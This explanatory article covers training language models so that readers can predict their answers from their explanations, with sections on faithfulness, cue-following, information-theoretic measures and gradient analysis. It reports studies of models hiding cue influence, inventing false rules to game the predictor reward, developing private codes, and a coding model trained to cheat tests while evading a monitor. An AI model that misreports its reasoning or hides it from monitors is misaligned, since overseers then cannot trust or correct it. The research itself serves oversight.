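# Training a model to explain itself predictably: does the explanation change, or the behavior?

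## How a model is trained to be predictable from its reasoning

Developers can train a language model so that someone who reads its written reasoning can predict how it will answer other questions. The idea comes from interpretability, the study of why machine-learning systems produce the outputs they do, where researchers commonly test an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict the system's behavior. In training, the model writes an explanation, a person or a second model uses it to make a prediction, and the model is rewarded if the prediction is correct. The reward may rise because the explanations become more honest, but also because the model's answers change and become easier to guess whatever it writes.

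People want predictable explanations for practical reasons. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, list user trust, finding out which variables influence a decision, predicting behavior on particular inputs, and checking for bias. Oversight has since become the most pressing use. Language models now monitor the reasoning of AI agents for signs of misconduct. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite the hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its monitor would probably have caught the activity had it been running. Davies and Bearman also report that OpenAI disclosed a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models.

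Debugging also depends on explanations. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case in which GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and preferred the woman. When the experimenters swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender, so a developer who relied on them would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

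### Explanations, rewards and gradients

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. *Chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It can change the answer because it comes first. For example, a model may work out a subtotal on one line and use it in the sum on the next. Models also write explanations after the answer, usually because a user asks why, but these come too late to affect the answer they describe. Both kinds of text are commonly called *explanations*.

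Neither kind is a readout of the model's computation. An explanation is *honest* (usually called *faithful* in the literature) if it correctly reports what the answer depended on. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, treat chain of thought as an intermediate product that training shapes to help the model reach a well-rewarded output, so it may leave out information that only a monitor needs. The text a customer sees may be even further from the computation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a provider may release a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and that summarizing can remove the hedges and self-corrections a monitor would need.

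A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training improves a score by following its *gradient*, which gives how fast the score would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The training program moves the weights a small step along the gradient and then recomputes it. In supervised fine-tuning, the score measures how closely the model reproduces example texts. In reinforcement learning, the score is a *reward*. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a number, and the update makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. In the simplest case, the number covers the whole response, including both the reasoning and the answer. The update strengthens whatever accompanied high reward, regardless of why the designer offered that reward.

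### What the predictor has to guess

The *target model* is the model whose behavior is being predicted, and the *predictor* is the person or model that guesses its answers. Hase and Bansal, building on a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, distinguish two prediction tasks. In *forward simulation*, the predictor sees an input and an explanation and guesses the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the predictor sees an input, the output and an explanation, and guesses the output for an altered version of the input. Forward simulation is trivial when the explanation reveals the answer, as a chain of thought usually does because its last line tends to state the conclusion. Hase and Bansal therefore ran their own forward test on new inputs that the explanations did not describe.

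The counterfactual version is stricter because the explanation must let a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model also answers "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation misdescribed how the model decides. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-4 and other models often failed this test, and that plausible-sounding explanations did no better than the rest, so asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for checking what it predicts.

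Newer models fail in the same way, though less often than the weakest ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when they reversed the genders.

To isolate what the explanation contributes, experimenters have the predictor guess twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor first guesses from the original question, the target model's answer and the altered question, then guesses again with the explanation added. Mayne and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 18 models and found that explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The comparison is not very informative unless the altered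 question is close to the original. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing their weights, and the altered question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The predictor then needs to know what the model believes about dollar bills, and an honest explanation of the first answer would not mention them.

### From test to reward

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, made the counterfactual test into a training method. Its core fits in one line. Let *x* be the original question, *e* the target model's explanation and *y* its answer. Let *x′* be the counterfactual question and *y′* the target model's answer to it, which the model gives in a separate conversation. The predictor *P* reads everything except *y′*, and the basic reward is

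R = 1 if P(x, e, y, x′) = y′, and R = 0 otherwise.

The target model produces three of these quantities, *e*, *y* and *y′*. An update can therefore make the guess match the answer by changing either the explanation or the answers. The formula does not include the correct answer to the question, and Hase and Potts explicitly take no position on which evidence a model should use. A model that defers to the opinion of a supposed Stanford professor may keep doing so, provided its reasoning reports that it defers.

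Many of the questions contain a *cue*, a planted hint that may sway the answer, and the counterfactual question is the same question with the cue removed. Cues are convenient for testing because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. The cues in the training set flipped the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 35% of questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark.

### One quiz question, three outcomes

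A quiz question asks, "Which city is the capital of Australia? (A) Canberra (B) Sydney," and the user adds, "I think the answer is B." Without that remark, the target model answers A. With it, the model answers B and writes that Sydney is the country's largest and best-known city. The user's opinion changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it. A predictor who reads this explanation will guess that the model also answers B without the remark. The reward is zero because that guess is wrong.

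Small open models usually don't mention a hint that changed their answer. Luo and colleagues measured how often explanations named the hint as a reason when it had flipped the answer, correcting for chance flips. The rate was about 23% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) detected the influence of hints with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. When a hint drove the answer, two of their three models acknowledged it in only 23% to 29% of cases.

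Training can turn the quiz question from a failure into a success in at least three ways.

| | Answer with the cue | Reason given in the text | Answer without the cue | Predictor's guess | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | B | Sydney's size | A | B | 0 |
| The model admits the cue | B | the user's opinion | A | A | 1 |
| The model stops following the cue | A | Canberra is the seat of government | A | A | 1 |
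| The model misreports the cause | B | a quiz rule that does not exist | A | A | 1 |

A model that acknowledges the cue might write that Canberra is the capital but that it will go along with the user. It still follows the cue, but a reader can now see why it gave the wrong answer. A model that stops following the cue gives the right answer, and its explanation is honest because the user's opinion no longer affects the answer. However, this model has not learned to report what influences it, so its explanation may still omit the next cue that changes its answer.

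Several groups have described these two repairs under different names. Anwar and colleagues call them *revelation*, where the text exposes an unchanged behavior, and *replacement*, where text and behavior change together, and they note that their training objective does not in itself favor either. Hong and colleagues rewarded agreement between a model's text and its internal computation, and which repair resulted depended on the task. On questions with hints, the model changed how it reported, while on two-digit multiplication it changed its calculation to follow the steps it had already been writing down.

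Researchers can also choose whether to change the explanation or the behavior. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning that an editor model had rewritten to acknowledge the cue. On kinds of cue absent from that training, the share of cue-driven answers that acknowledged the cue rose from 8% to 43%. They trained another copy to ignore cues. Unfamiliar cues then swayed it 2.5% of the time, down from 10%, but the share of swayed answers that acknowledged the cue also fell, to 4%. Training to ignore cues generally means training for consistency. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, record a model's response to a clean question and then train it to give the same response when the user suggests a wrong option. Luo and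 colleagues get a similar effect without training by deleting from the question whatever the explanation failed to credit and asking again, so that the answer fits the explanation.

The benign change in behavior is for the model to ignore the cue. A model that learned to answer B with or without the remark would also earn the reward, and it could keep its original paragraph about the size of Sydney.

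In the last row of the table, only the wording changes, and the text becomes less honest. This outcome is easy to overlook because the score looks like a success. The original explanation omitted the cause, while the new one invents a rule that obliges the model to choose B, which happens to point the predictor toward A. A cruder version is for the model to blame the cue whenever it picks the cue's option. Suppose that the cue changes the model's answer to that option on 35 of 100 questions, and that the model would have chosen it anyway on 10 more. A predictor that trusts the explanations is right 35 times if the model blames the cue in all 45 cases, but only 10 times if the model never mentions it. Always blaming the cue therefore more than triples the score on these questions, even though 10 of the confessions are false. A reward that also penalized false confessions heavily enough would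 remove the advantage.

There is some evidence that text can drift in this direction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on two Qwen models trained to explain their own behavior. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Anwar and colleagues also warn that a model could develop a private code, in which phrases take on meanings that an outside reader does not share. To obtain a test case, the same group trained a coding model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. It cheated on 86% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Because that model was rewarded for escaping detection, the opposite of being predictable, the result shows that optimization can make a model's text stop matching its behavior, but not how often a reward for correct prediction would do so.

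Whether training changes the explanation or the behavior matters most when circumstances change afterward. Turpin and colleagues later rewarded all their models for following cues to wrong answers, and every model learned to do so almost always. The model that had first learned to admit cues followed one without saying so in 6% of responses, compared with 99% for the model that had first learned to ignore them. Before that second round of training, however, the model that ignored cues would have been more useful to someone who only wanted to know the capital of Australia.

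A single run can mix these outcomes, even on one set of questions, and the average reward doesn't distinguish between them. When the predictor's score rises, the question is therefore how much of the rise comes from explanations that report the causes of the answers more accurately, how much from changes in the answers themselves, with or without the cue, and how much from text that makes the answers easier to predict but reports their causes less accurately.

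## What a predictor's success says about an explanation

When someone reads a model's explanation and then correctly predicts its next answer, the explanation may not have helped. The reader may know the model's habits, or may know the right answer and expect the model to give it. Four distinct properties often occur together. An explanation can be *honest*, in the sense already given, *useful*, if it helps someone predict the model's other answers, and *plausible*, if it sounds right to a reader. The model's behavior is *predictable* if a predictor can guess its answers, with or without an explanation.

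### Cases that pull the properties apart

A model that writes "I choose at random" and then does so is honest but unpredictable. GPT-5.2 gave a similar explanation when Mayne and colleagues presented it with a crash dilemma in which five people would die either way. It wrote that it had picked the first option "arbitrarily". Their test collects only one answer to each question, so it cannot distinguish an arbitrary choice from a hidden preference. To do that, they would have to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary.

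If a model always answers A, a reader who knows its record can predict every answer, even if the model's explanations are nonsense. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models that Mayne and colleagues tested, picked the same class almost every time.

An honest explanation can also be useless to its reader. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's raw weights, which determine the output exactly, though nobody can predict the output by reading them. In their subtler example, a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but wrongly classes pigs as non-omnivores. It answers "no" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", which is consistent with its explanation. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores predicts "yes" and concludes that the explanation was misleading.

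Plausible explanations often fail to predict a model's other answers. In a study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". Across many explanations, the correlation between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it predicted other answers was about 0.01. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.39, so noisy ratings alone do not account for the near-zero correlation.

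Chen and colleagues measure usefulness by *precision*. They take altered versions of the original question for which the explanation implies an answer, and count how often the model gives that answer. GPT-4's explanations scored 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions. When models had to justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure is sensitive to an explanation's content. Chen and colleagues also measure *generality*, which is how varied the altered questions are, because a reader learns little from an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question.

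But high precision doesn't show that the explanation was needed. A model that answered "yes" to everything would have perfect precision whenever its explanations implied "yes". *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares how well people and language models guess with and without the explanation. Accuracy without the explanation is the *no-explanation baseline*, and the improvement over that baseline is the *explanation gain*.

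### Two ways to reduce uncertainty

Information theory shows how behavior and text each contribute to a good prediction. Imagine an ideal predictor that knows how often the target model gives each answer in each situation, and which explanations accompany which answers. Let Y′ be the target model's answer to the altered question and E its explanation. Let X be everything else the predictor sees: the original question, the answer to it and the altered question. Then

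H(Y′|X,E) = H(Y′|X) − I(Y′;E|X).

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. The vertical bar means "given", so H(Y′|X) is the average uncertainty about the next answer before the predictor reads the explanation, and H(Y′|X,E) is the average uncertainty remaining afterward. I(Y′;E|X) is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits of uncertainty the explanation removes. The identity follows from the definition of mutual information, so it holds for any model and any kind of text.

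The table applies it to a target model that chooses between two options.

| Target model | Uncertainty before reading (bits) | Information in the text (bits) | Uncertainty after reading (bits) | Best accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers A and B equally often; the text is uninformative | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% / 50% |
| Answers A and B equally often; the text makes a reader 90% sure | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 50% / 90% |
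| Answers A 80% of the time; the text makes a reader 90% sure | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 80% / 90% |
| Answers A 90% of the time; the text is uninformative | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 90% / 90% |
| Always answers A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% / 100% |

The three middle rows end with the same uncertainty and the same accuracy, so we can't tell from the final score alone whether it came from informative explanations or more regular answers. An explanation can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with, so it has less to add as behavior becomes more predictable. If the model is fully predictable, even an honest explanation can't improve the prediction.

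A predictor can have low uncertainty about a model's answers even when they vary from question to question. For example, anyone who can add can predict every answer from a model that adds correctly.

High mutual information also doesn't require honesty. Suppose a model writes that it would choose A on the altered question whenever it will choose B, and that it would choose B whenever it will choose A. Every explanation is false, but if the two answers are equally common, each explanation still carries a full bit of information about the answer, because an ideal predictor learns to invert them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that mutual information is also positive when the reasoning is an after-the-fact justification or contains excerpts of the output.

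The same work proves a limit on how much this information can improve accuracy. The proof is for a monitor that reads a chain of thought and predicts some property of the resulting output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, but the algebra also applies to altered questions. An ideal monitor's gain in accuracy is between 0 and √(2I), where I is the mutual information in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the text carries no information, there is no gain. Otherwise the limit is loose. In the second row of the table, it allows a gain of 86 percentage points, and the actual gain is 40.

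An explanation may also give the reader information without changing how accurately they predict the model's answers. If a model answers A 90% of the time, explanations might raise the reader's confidence in A to 99% on half the questions and lower it to 81% on the rest. The reader's best guess is still A on every question, so accuracy stays at 90%.

Real predictors are imperfect in ways that distort both terms of the identity. Anwar and colleagues distinguish an *information gap*, where the monitor incorrectly models how the target model gets from its reasoning to its output, from *elicitation error*, where the monitor would misjudge the property even if it were given the output. A predictor with a large information gap may predict no better with informative text than without it. Using the target model as its own monitor removes this gap by construction, and may be the only way to read a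 private code.

A poor predictor also makes the target model look less predictable than it is. Without explanations, the five predictors that Mayne and colleagues used guessed Qwen3-0.6B's answers correctly only 66% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B almost always picks one class, so the predictors should have done better by repeating the answer they had just seen, but they had not seen its record of answers. An explanation would improve such a predictor's accuracy even if it only made the predictor stop expecting the answer to change.

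### Explanations that give the answer away

Forward simulation is open to *leakage*, where the explanation reveals the answer to be predicted. Leakage is normal in human explanations. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time in a set of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Models' explanations can leak too. In one example, the question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. A model explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, and "exhaustion" was one of the options.

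Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in an explanation, since good explanations often mention the conclusion. They want to know whether the rest of the text helps. Their predictor, a small language model called T5-Base, guesses each answer three times: from the input and the explanation, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct guess, the example counts as leaking. For example i, let gᵢ be 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. With n₀ nonleaking and n₁ leaking examples, the *leakage-adjusted simulatability* score is

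LAS = ½ [ (1/n₀) Σ gᵢ over nonleaking examples + (1/n₁) Σ gᵢ over leaking examples ].

Each group counts for half of the adjusted score, whatever its size. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. The predictor gets 60 of those 90 examples right from the input alone and all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 33 points. It gets six of the other ten right from the input alone and four with the explanation, a loss of 20 points. The ordinary explanation gain over all 100 examples is 28 points, but the adjusted score is only about 7, because the explanations that don't leak mislead the predictor and count for half.

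The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, the predictor was 92.3% accurate with one model's explanations and 90.1% accurate with human ones, but the model's adjusted score was −1.3 and the human score was 14.7. On the sentence pairs, the same type of model reached 99.97% accuracy but an adjusted score of only 4.3, with a margin of error almost as large. Crowd workers' ratings did not track the adjusted score. They correlated most strongly with whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, so training on people's approval could reward leakage.

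The score can fail when the target model is predictable. If the target always answers A, a predictor trained on its outputs will guess A from any explanation, even an irrelevant one. Every example then counts as leaking, even when the explanation reveals nothing, so the nonleaking half of the score is undefined. A developer who trained a model on the score, as Hase and colleagues did with a simplified version that penalized leakage, would need to check the model's behavior separately.

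Another way to control for leakage is to remove the revealing text. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues deleted detected copies of the final answer from the reasoning and found that monitors did almost as well without them. Asking about an altered question, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids the most direct leakage but not all of it. A model could write "without the user's remark I would have answered A", which gives away the answer to the altered question without giving a reason for it. That forecast may be true, but it helps predict the answer only for that one alteration, while "I followed the user's opinion" helps for any opinion the user might express.

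### The gain as a share of what was possible

An explanation cannot add much when the predictor is already doing well. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the explanation gain by the largest gain that was possible. If A₀ is accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is accuracy with it, their *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference on average, and a negative score means they misled the predictor. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. Normalizing can change how two models rank. Qwen 3 8B gained more than Gemini 3 Flash in percentage points (8.1 against 7.8), but less as a share of the possible improvement (29% against 31%).

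The questions came from seven datasets, six of them tables of records about patients, employees and others. In one, the question is whether a patient has heart disease, given features such as age, chest pain and blood pressure. The altered question usually uses another record from the same table that differs in at most two features, which keeps the alterations realistic. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the normalized gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%. It rose with model size among the small Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

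The normalized gain varied widely around the averages. It was 43% for diabetes records but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where some small models' explanations made predictions worse (the gain was −30% for Gemma 3 12B). Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were *highly misleading*, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

Random variation in the answers explains less than half of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were 36% and 35%.

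The normalized gain alone doesn't show what training changed. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 82% before training and from 95% to 97% after it. The normalized gain is 40% both times, while the gain in percentage points falls from 12 to 2. The final accuracy is higher after training mostly because the baseline is higher, and seeing this requires comparing both accuracies before and after training.

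### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor can also do well by answering the question itself and assuming that the target model agrees. To test for this, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as ones that infer a person's occupation from a short biography or an emotion from a comment. They chose the test texts so that each classifier was right on half and wrong on half, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

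Predictors given only a task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a predictor must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably many of the misclassified texts are ambiguous and lead both systems to the same wrong answer. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions little. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method summarized the "dentist" class with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both sets of explanations led to the same average score, 0.712.

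The predictors generally did slightly worse when explicitly told to simulate the classifier. Explanations helped most on comments with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictor could not easily solve the task without them.

One possible remedy is to rename the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, so that the predictor must learn what each one means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues show that this rewards leakage, using a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class. If "Class_0" stands for surgeons, the explanation for a "Class_0" prediction is "surgeon". The predictor can then work out what the labels mean and go back to solving the task. This explanation contains nothing about how the classifier decides, but it outscored every genuine method of the same type. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a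 baseline in any test with renamed classes, along with several predictors and a larger share of the target model's errors.

These predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. The explanations also described separate classifiers, whereas explanation training uses a model's account of its own answers. The shortcut is still available there. In the quiz about Australia's capital, a predictor that can answer Canberra itself can guess what the model will choose once the user's remark is removed, without using the explanation.

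### Does a positive gain show honesty?

There is a good argument that a predictor's success can show that an explanation is honest. Honesty concerns what the answer depended on, meaning how the answer would change if the input changed. A text that let readers predict the answers to every relevant change in the input would have to describe those dependencies correctly, at least in a form its readers could decode. It might still misdescribe the internal steps, since different computations can produce the same answers, but users would still learn from it what influences the model.

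Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence that current explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation helped predictors equally, the replacement would not matter. In all five families, a model's own explanations helped predictors more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, even when the replacement came from a stronger model.

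One case shows how this can happen. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her short tenure, and Sonnet's on her low salary for someone of her age and education. In an altered version of her record, she had a longer tenure and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed a model's new prediction correctly when they read its own explanation and incorrectly when they read the other model's.

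The same experiment also provides the best evidence that honesty doesn't explain the whole gain. The normalized gain was 35.9% with GPT-5 models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations borrowed from other families. Across the five families, borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain from a model's own explanations, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the reasons behind the target model's answer. Some borrowed explanations may still be accurate, because models trained on similar data weigh evidence similarly, but the predictor would benefit from them whether or not the target model could report its own reasons.

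*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a larger difference of the same kind. In that paper, the altered question was another question about the same passage. Chain of thought raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written after the answer. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage. In one example, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the predictor correctly guessed that the model would decline to say when that office was founded.

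Some of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' own bias. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, predictors far too often predicted that the altered question would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without an explanation and 20% of the time with one. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and gained less from explanations, about 5 percentage points compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. The gain therefore depends on both the target model and the predictor, and replacing the predictor can change it even if the explanations stay the same.

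The difference in gain between a model's own explanations and borrowed ones is thus better evidence of honesty than the total gain, and it is much smaller. Even that difference could come from a private code or a telltale style, so the choice of altered questions matters. For example, if the user had said "I think the answer is A" instead, the invented quiz rule would still require B, but the model would answer A, and a predictor that trusted the rule would be wrong.

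## Where the training signal goes: the text, the answer, or both

In the quiz about Australia's capital, the model can earn the reward by admitting that the user's remark influenced its answer, by answering Canberra despite the remark, or by answering Sydney even when the user makes no remark. Which of these happens depends on how strongly training pushes the model toward each.

### Three terms in one gradient

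Let θ stand for the target model's weights. For one question and its altered version, the average reward is the chance that the predictor guesses the answer to the altered question:

R(θ) = Σ p(e|x) · p(y|x,e) · p(y′|x′) · q(y′|x,e,y,x′).

The sum runs over every possible explanation *e*, original answer *y* and counterfactual answer *y′*. The first three factors are the target model's probabilities of writing the explanation, giving the original answer after it, and giving the counterfactual answer in a separate conversation. All three depend on θ. The last factor, q, is the probability that the predictor guesses *y′* after reading everything else.

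There is a general rule for the gradient of such an average, which Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, prove for any chain of random choices. For each random choice, take the gradient of the log-probability of what came out, multiply it by the score that depends on it, and add up the results. Here that gives

∇R = E[ r ∇log p(e|x) + r ∇log p(y|x,e) + r ∇log p(y′|x′) ],

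where r is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over samples. Each ∇log p is the direction in which the weights must move to make that particular text or answer more probable.

The text term makes explanations more probable if they led the predictor to guess correctly. The original-answer term does the same for answers to the question with the cue, and the counterfactual-answer term for answers to the question without it. Suppose that without the cue, the model usually answers Canberra but occasionally answers Sydney. A predictor that has read an explanation about Sydney's size guesses Sydney. That guess is right only when the model answers Sydney, so the counterfactual-answer term makes that answer more common. The model would then get the question wrong even without the misleading cue.

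The rule needs the predictor's guesses but not its gradient, so the predictor can be a person or a closed commercial model. But if the predictor shares weights with the target model, q also depends on θ. The rule then has a fourth term, which lets the model raise the reward by getting better at guessing.

### What a fixed label leaves open

A developer can remove the counterfactual-answer term by recording *y′* before the update and treating it as a fixed label, as Hase and Potts do. Their training objective still trains the explanation and the original answer together, because it contains log p(e,y|x) = log p(e|x) + log p(y|x,e). In the quiz, the fixed label is Canberra. The model can still earn the reward by acknowledging the cue in its explanation or by ignoring the cue when it answers, but the update does not reinforce answering Sydney when the remark is absent.

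The update can still change the counterfactual answer as a side effect, because the same weights produce every answer and every explanation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to say, when asked separately, how its answer would change if the cue were removed. They took the correct responses from the original model's behavior and never updated them. The training didn't reward or penalize the quiz answers themselves, but those answers drifted sharply within the first 1,000 steps. By the end, the model gave the same answers as the original model to both versions of a question only about 54% of the time. Almost all of the drift was in answers to questions that contained the cue, so in this case the side effect mostly changed *y* rather than *y′*.

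Guo and colleagues also looked for the shared machinery. They copied internal activations from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer and the explanation shifted. Where copying moved the answer, it tended to move the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.53 in this model and 0.89 in a second copy, which they had also penalized for changing its answers.

Training on text can affect behavior well outside the training questions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), the experimenters trained models in a single setting, where the model played an ordinary person talking to a counselor. Models trained to express the belief that they were worthless gave up 9 to 14 percentage points more often after being told that an answer was wrong.

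Side effects like these need not make a model easier to predict, because the gradient doesn't select them for that. Guo and colleagues checked this for the penalized copy, whose answers had also drifted, though less. They trained a fresh Qwen3-8B to explain the drifted behavior, and it matched that behavior 78.5% of the time. The penalized copy had matched the original behavior equally often, so the drifted behavior was no easier to learn. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) got less reassuring results in *Strangers to Themselves*, where they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. Their measure of acquiescence, the tendency to agree, shifted by 0.04 in the most stable model and 0.27 in the least stable. On a test of discrimination in decisions, three models became easier to forecast from the average behavior of other models, while the fourth became harder. Blandfort and Pawar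 suggest that the behavior changed because of shared weights.

Drift matters more when the labels change during training. Hase and Potts generate new labels before each round so that they describe the current model. Suppose that after one round the model answers Sydney even without the user's remark. Sydney then becomes the label for the next round, and the old paragraph about the city's size, which previously received no reward, now receives the full reward. Training then reinforces an explanation that omits the cue, although no update rewarded the model for changing its counterfactual answer.

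Research on performative prediction, where predictions influence what they predict, separates the same two effects. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) consider a bank that predicts defaults from the number of credit lines a customer has open, and customers respond by opening more. They split the gradient of the bank's loss into a part that treats the current data as fixed and a part that accounts for how the data shift when the model changes. A standard method, repeated gradient descent, follows only the first part but draws new data after each step. The comparison with explanation training is this reference's own. Training that produces a new label each round but treats it as fixed when computing the gradient omits the part that runs through the label, although the label still changes between rounds.

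Keeping the first round's labels would stop this feedback, but the explanations might then describe the model's old behavior. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the training changes the behavior it teaches the model to describe.

Developers can also restore the missing incentive through how they choose between trained models. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small test in which a learner predicts two random numbers. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, which makes future predictions easier. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this. When Krueger and colleagues trained many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best, the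 learners often manipulated their own targets. A developer who trains several explanation models and keeps the one with the highest predictor accuracy applies the same kind of selection, though a single choice among a few models is much weaker than hundreds of rounds of copying.

### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

The effect of a reward on the explanation text depends on whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. If the model answers first, the joint probability of answer y and explanation e given input x is p(y|x) · p(e|x,y). A developer can then drop the answer term, p(y|x), and train only the explanation, so that training can change the answer only through shared weights.

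Hase and colleagues trained a model on the simplified version of their leakage-adjusted score. Their reward for the predictor's success multiplied only the log-probability of the explanation, and they note that the model's predictions "are not optimized to agree with the simulator". They also kept training the same weights on the task's correct labels, which would tend to keep the answers from changing. Task accuracy did not change significantly, and the largest drop was 3.4 percentage points. This is only weak evidence that the answers stayed the same, because a model can make different mistakes at the same accuracy.

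When the reasoning comes first, training only the text is not enough to protect the answer. The chance that the model answers B is

p(B|x) = Σ p(e|x) · p(B|x,e),

so it changes whenever the mix of reasoning changes. Suppose the model leans on the user's opinion in 60% of its attempts and then answers B 95% of the time, while after any other reasoning it answers B 5% of the time. It answers B in 59% of attempts overall. If training cuts the reasoning that leans on the user to 20% of attempts, the figure falls to 23%, even though the model gets from its reasoning to its answer exactly as before.

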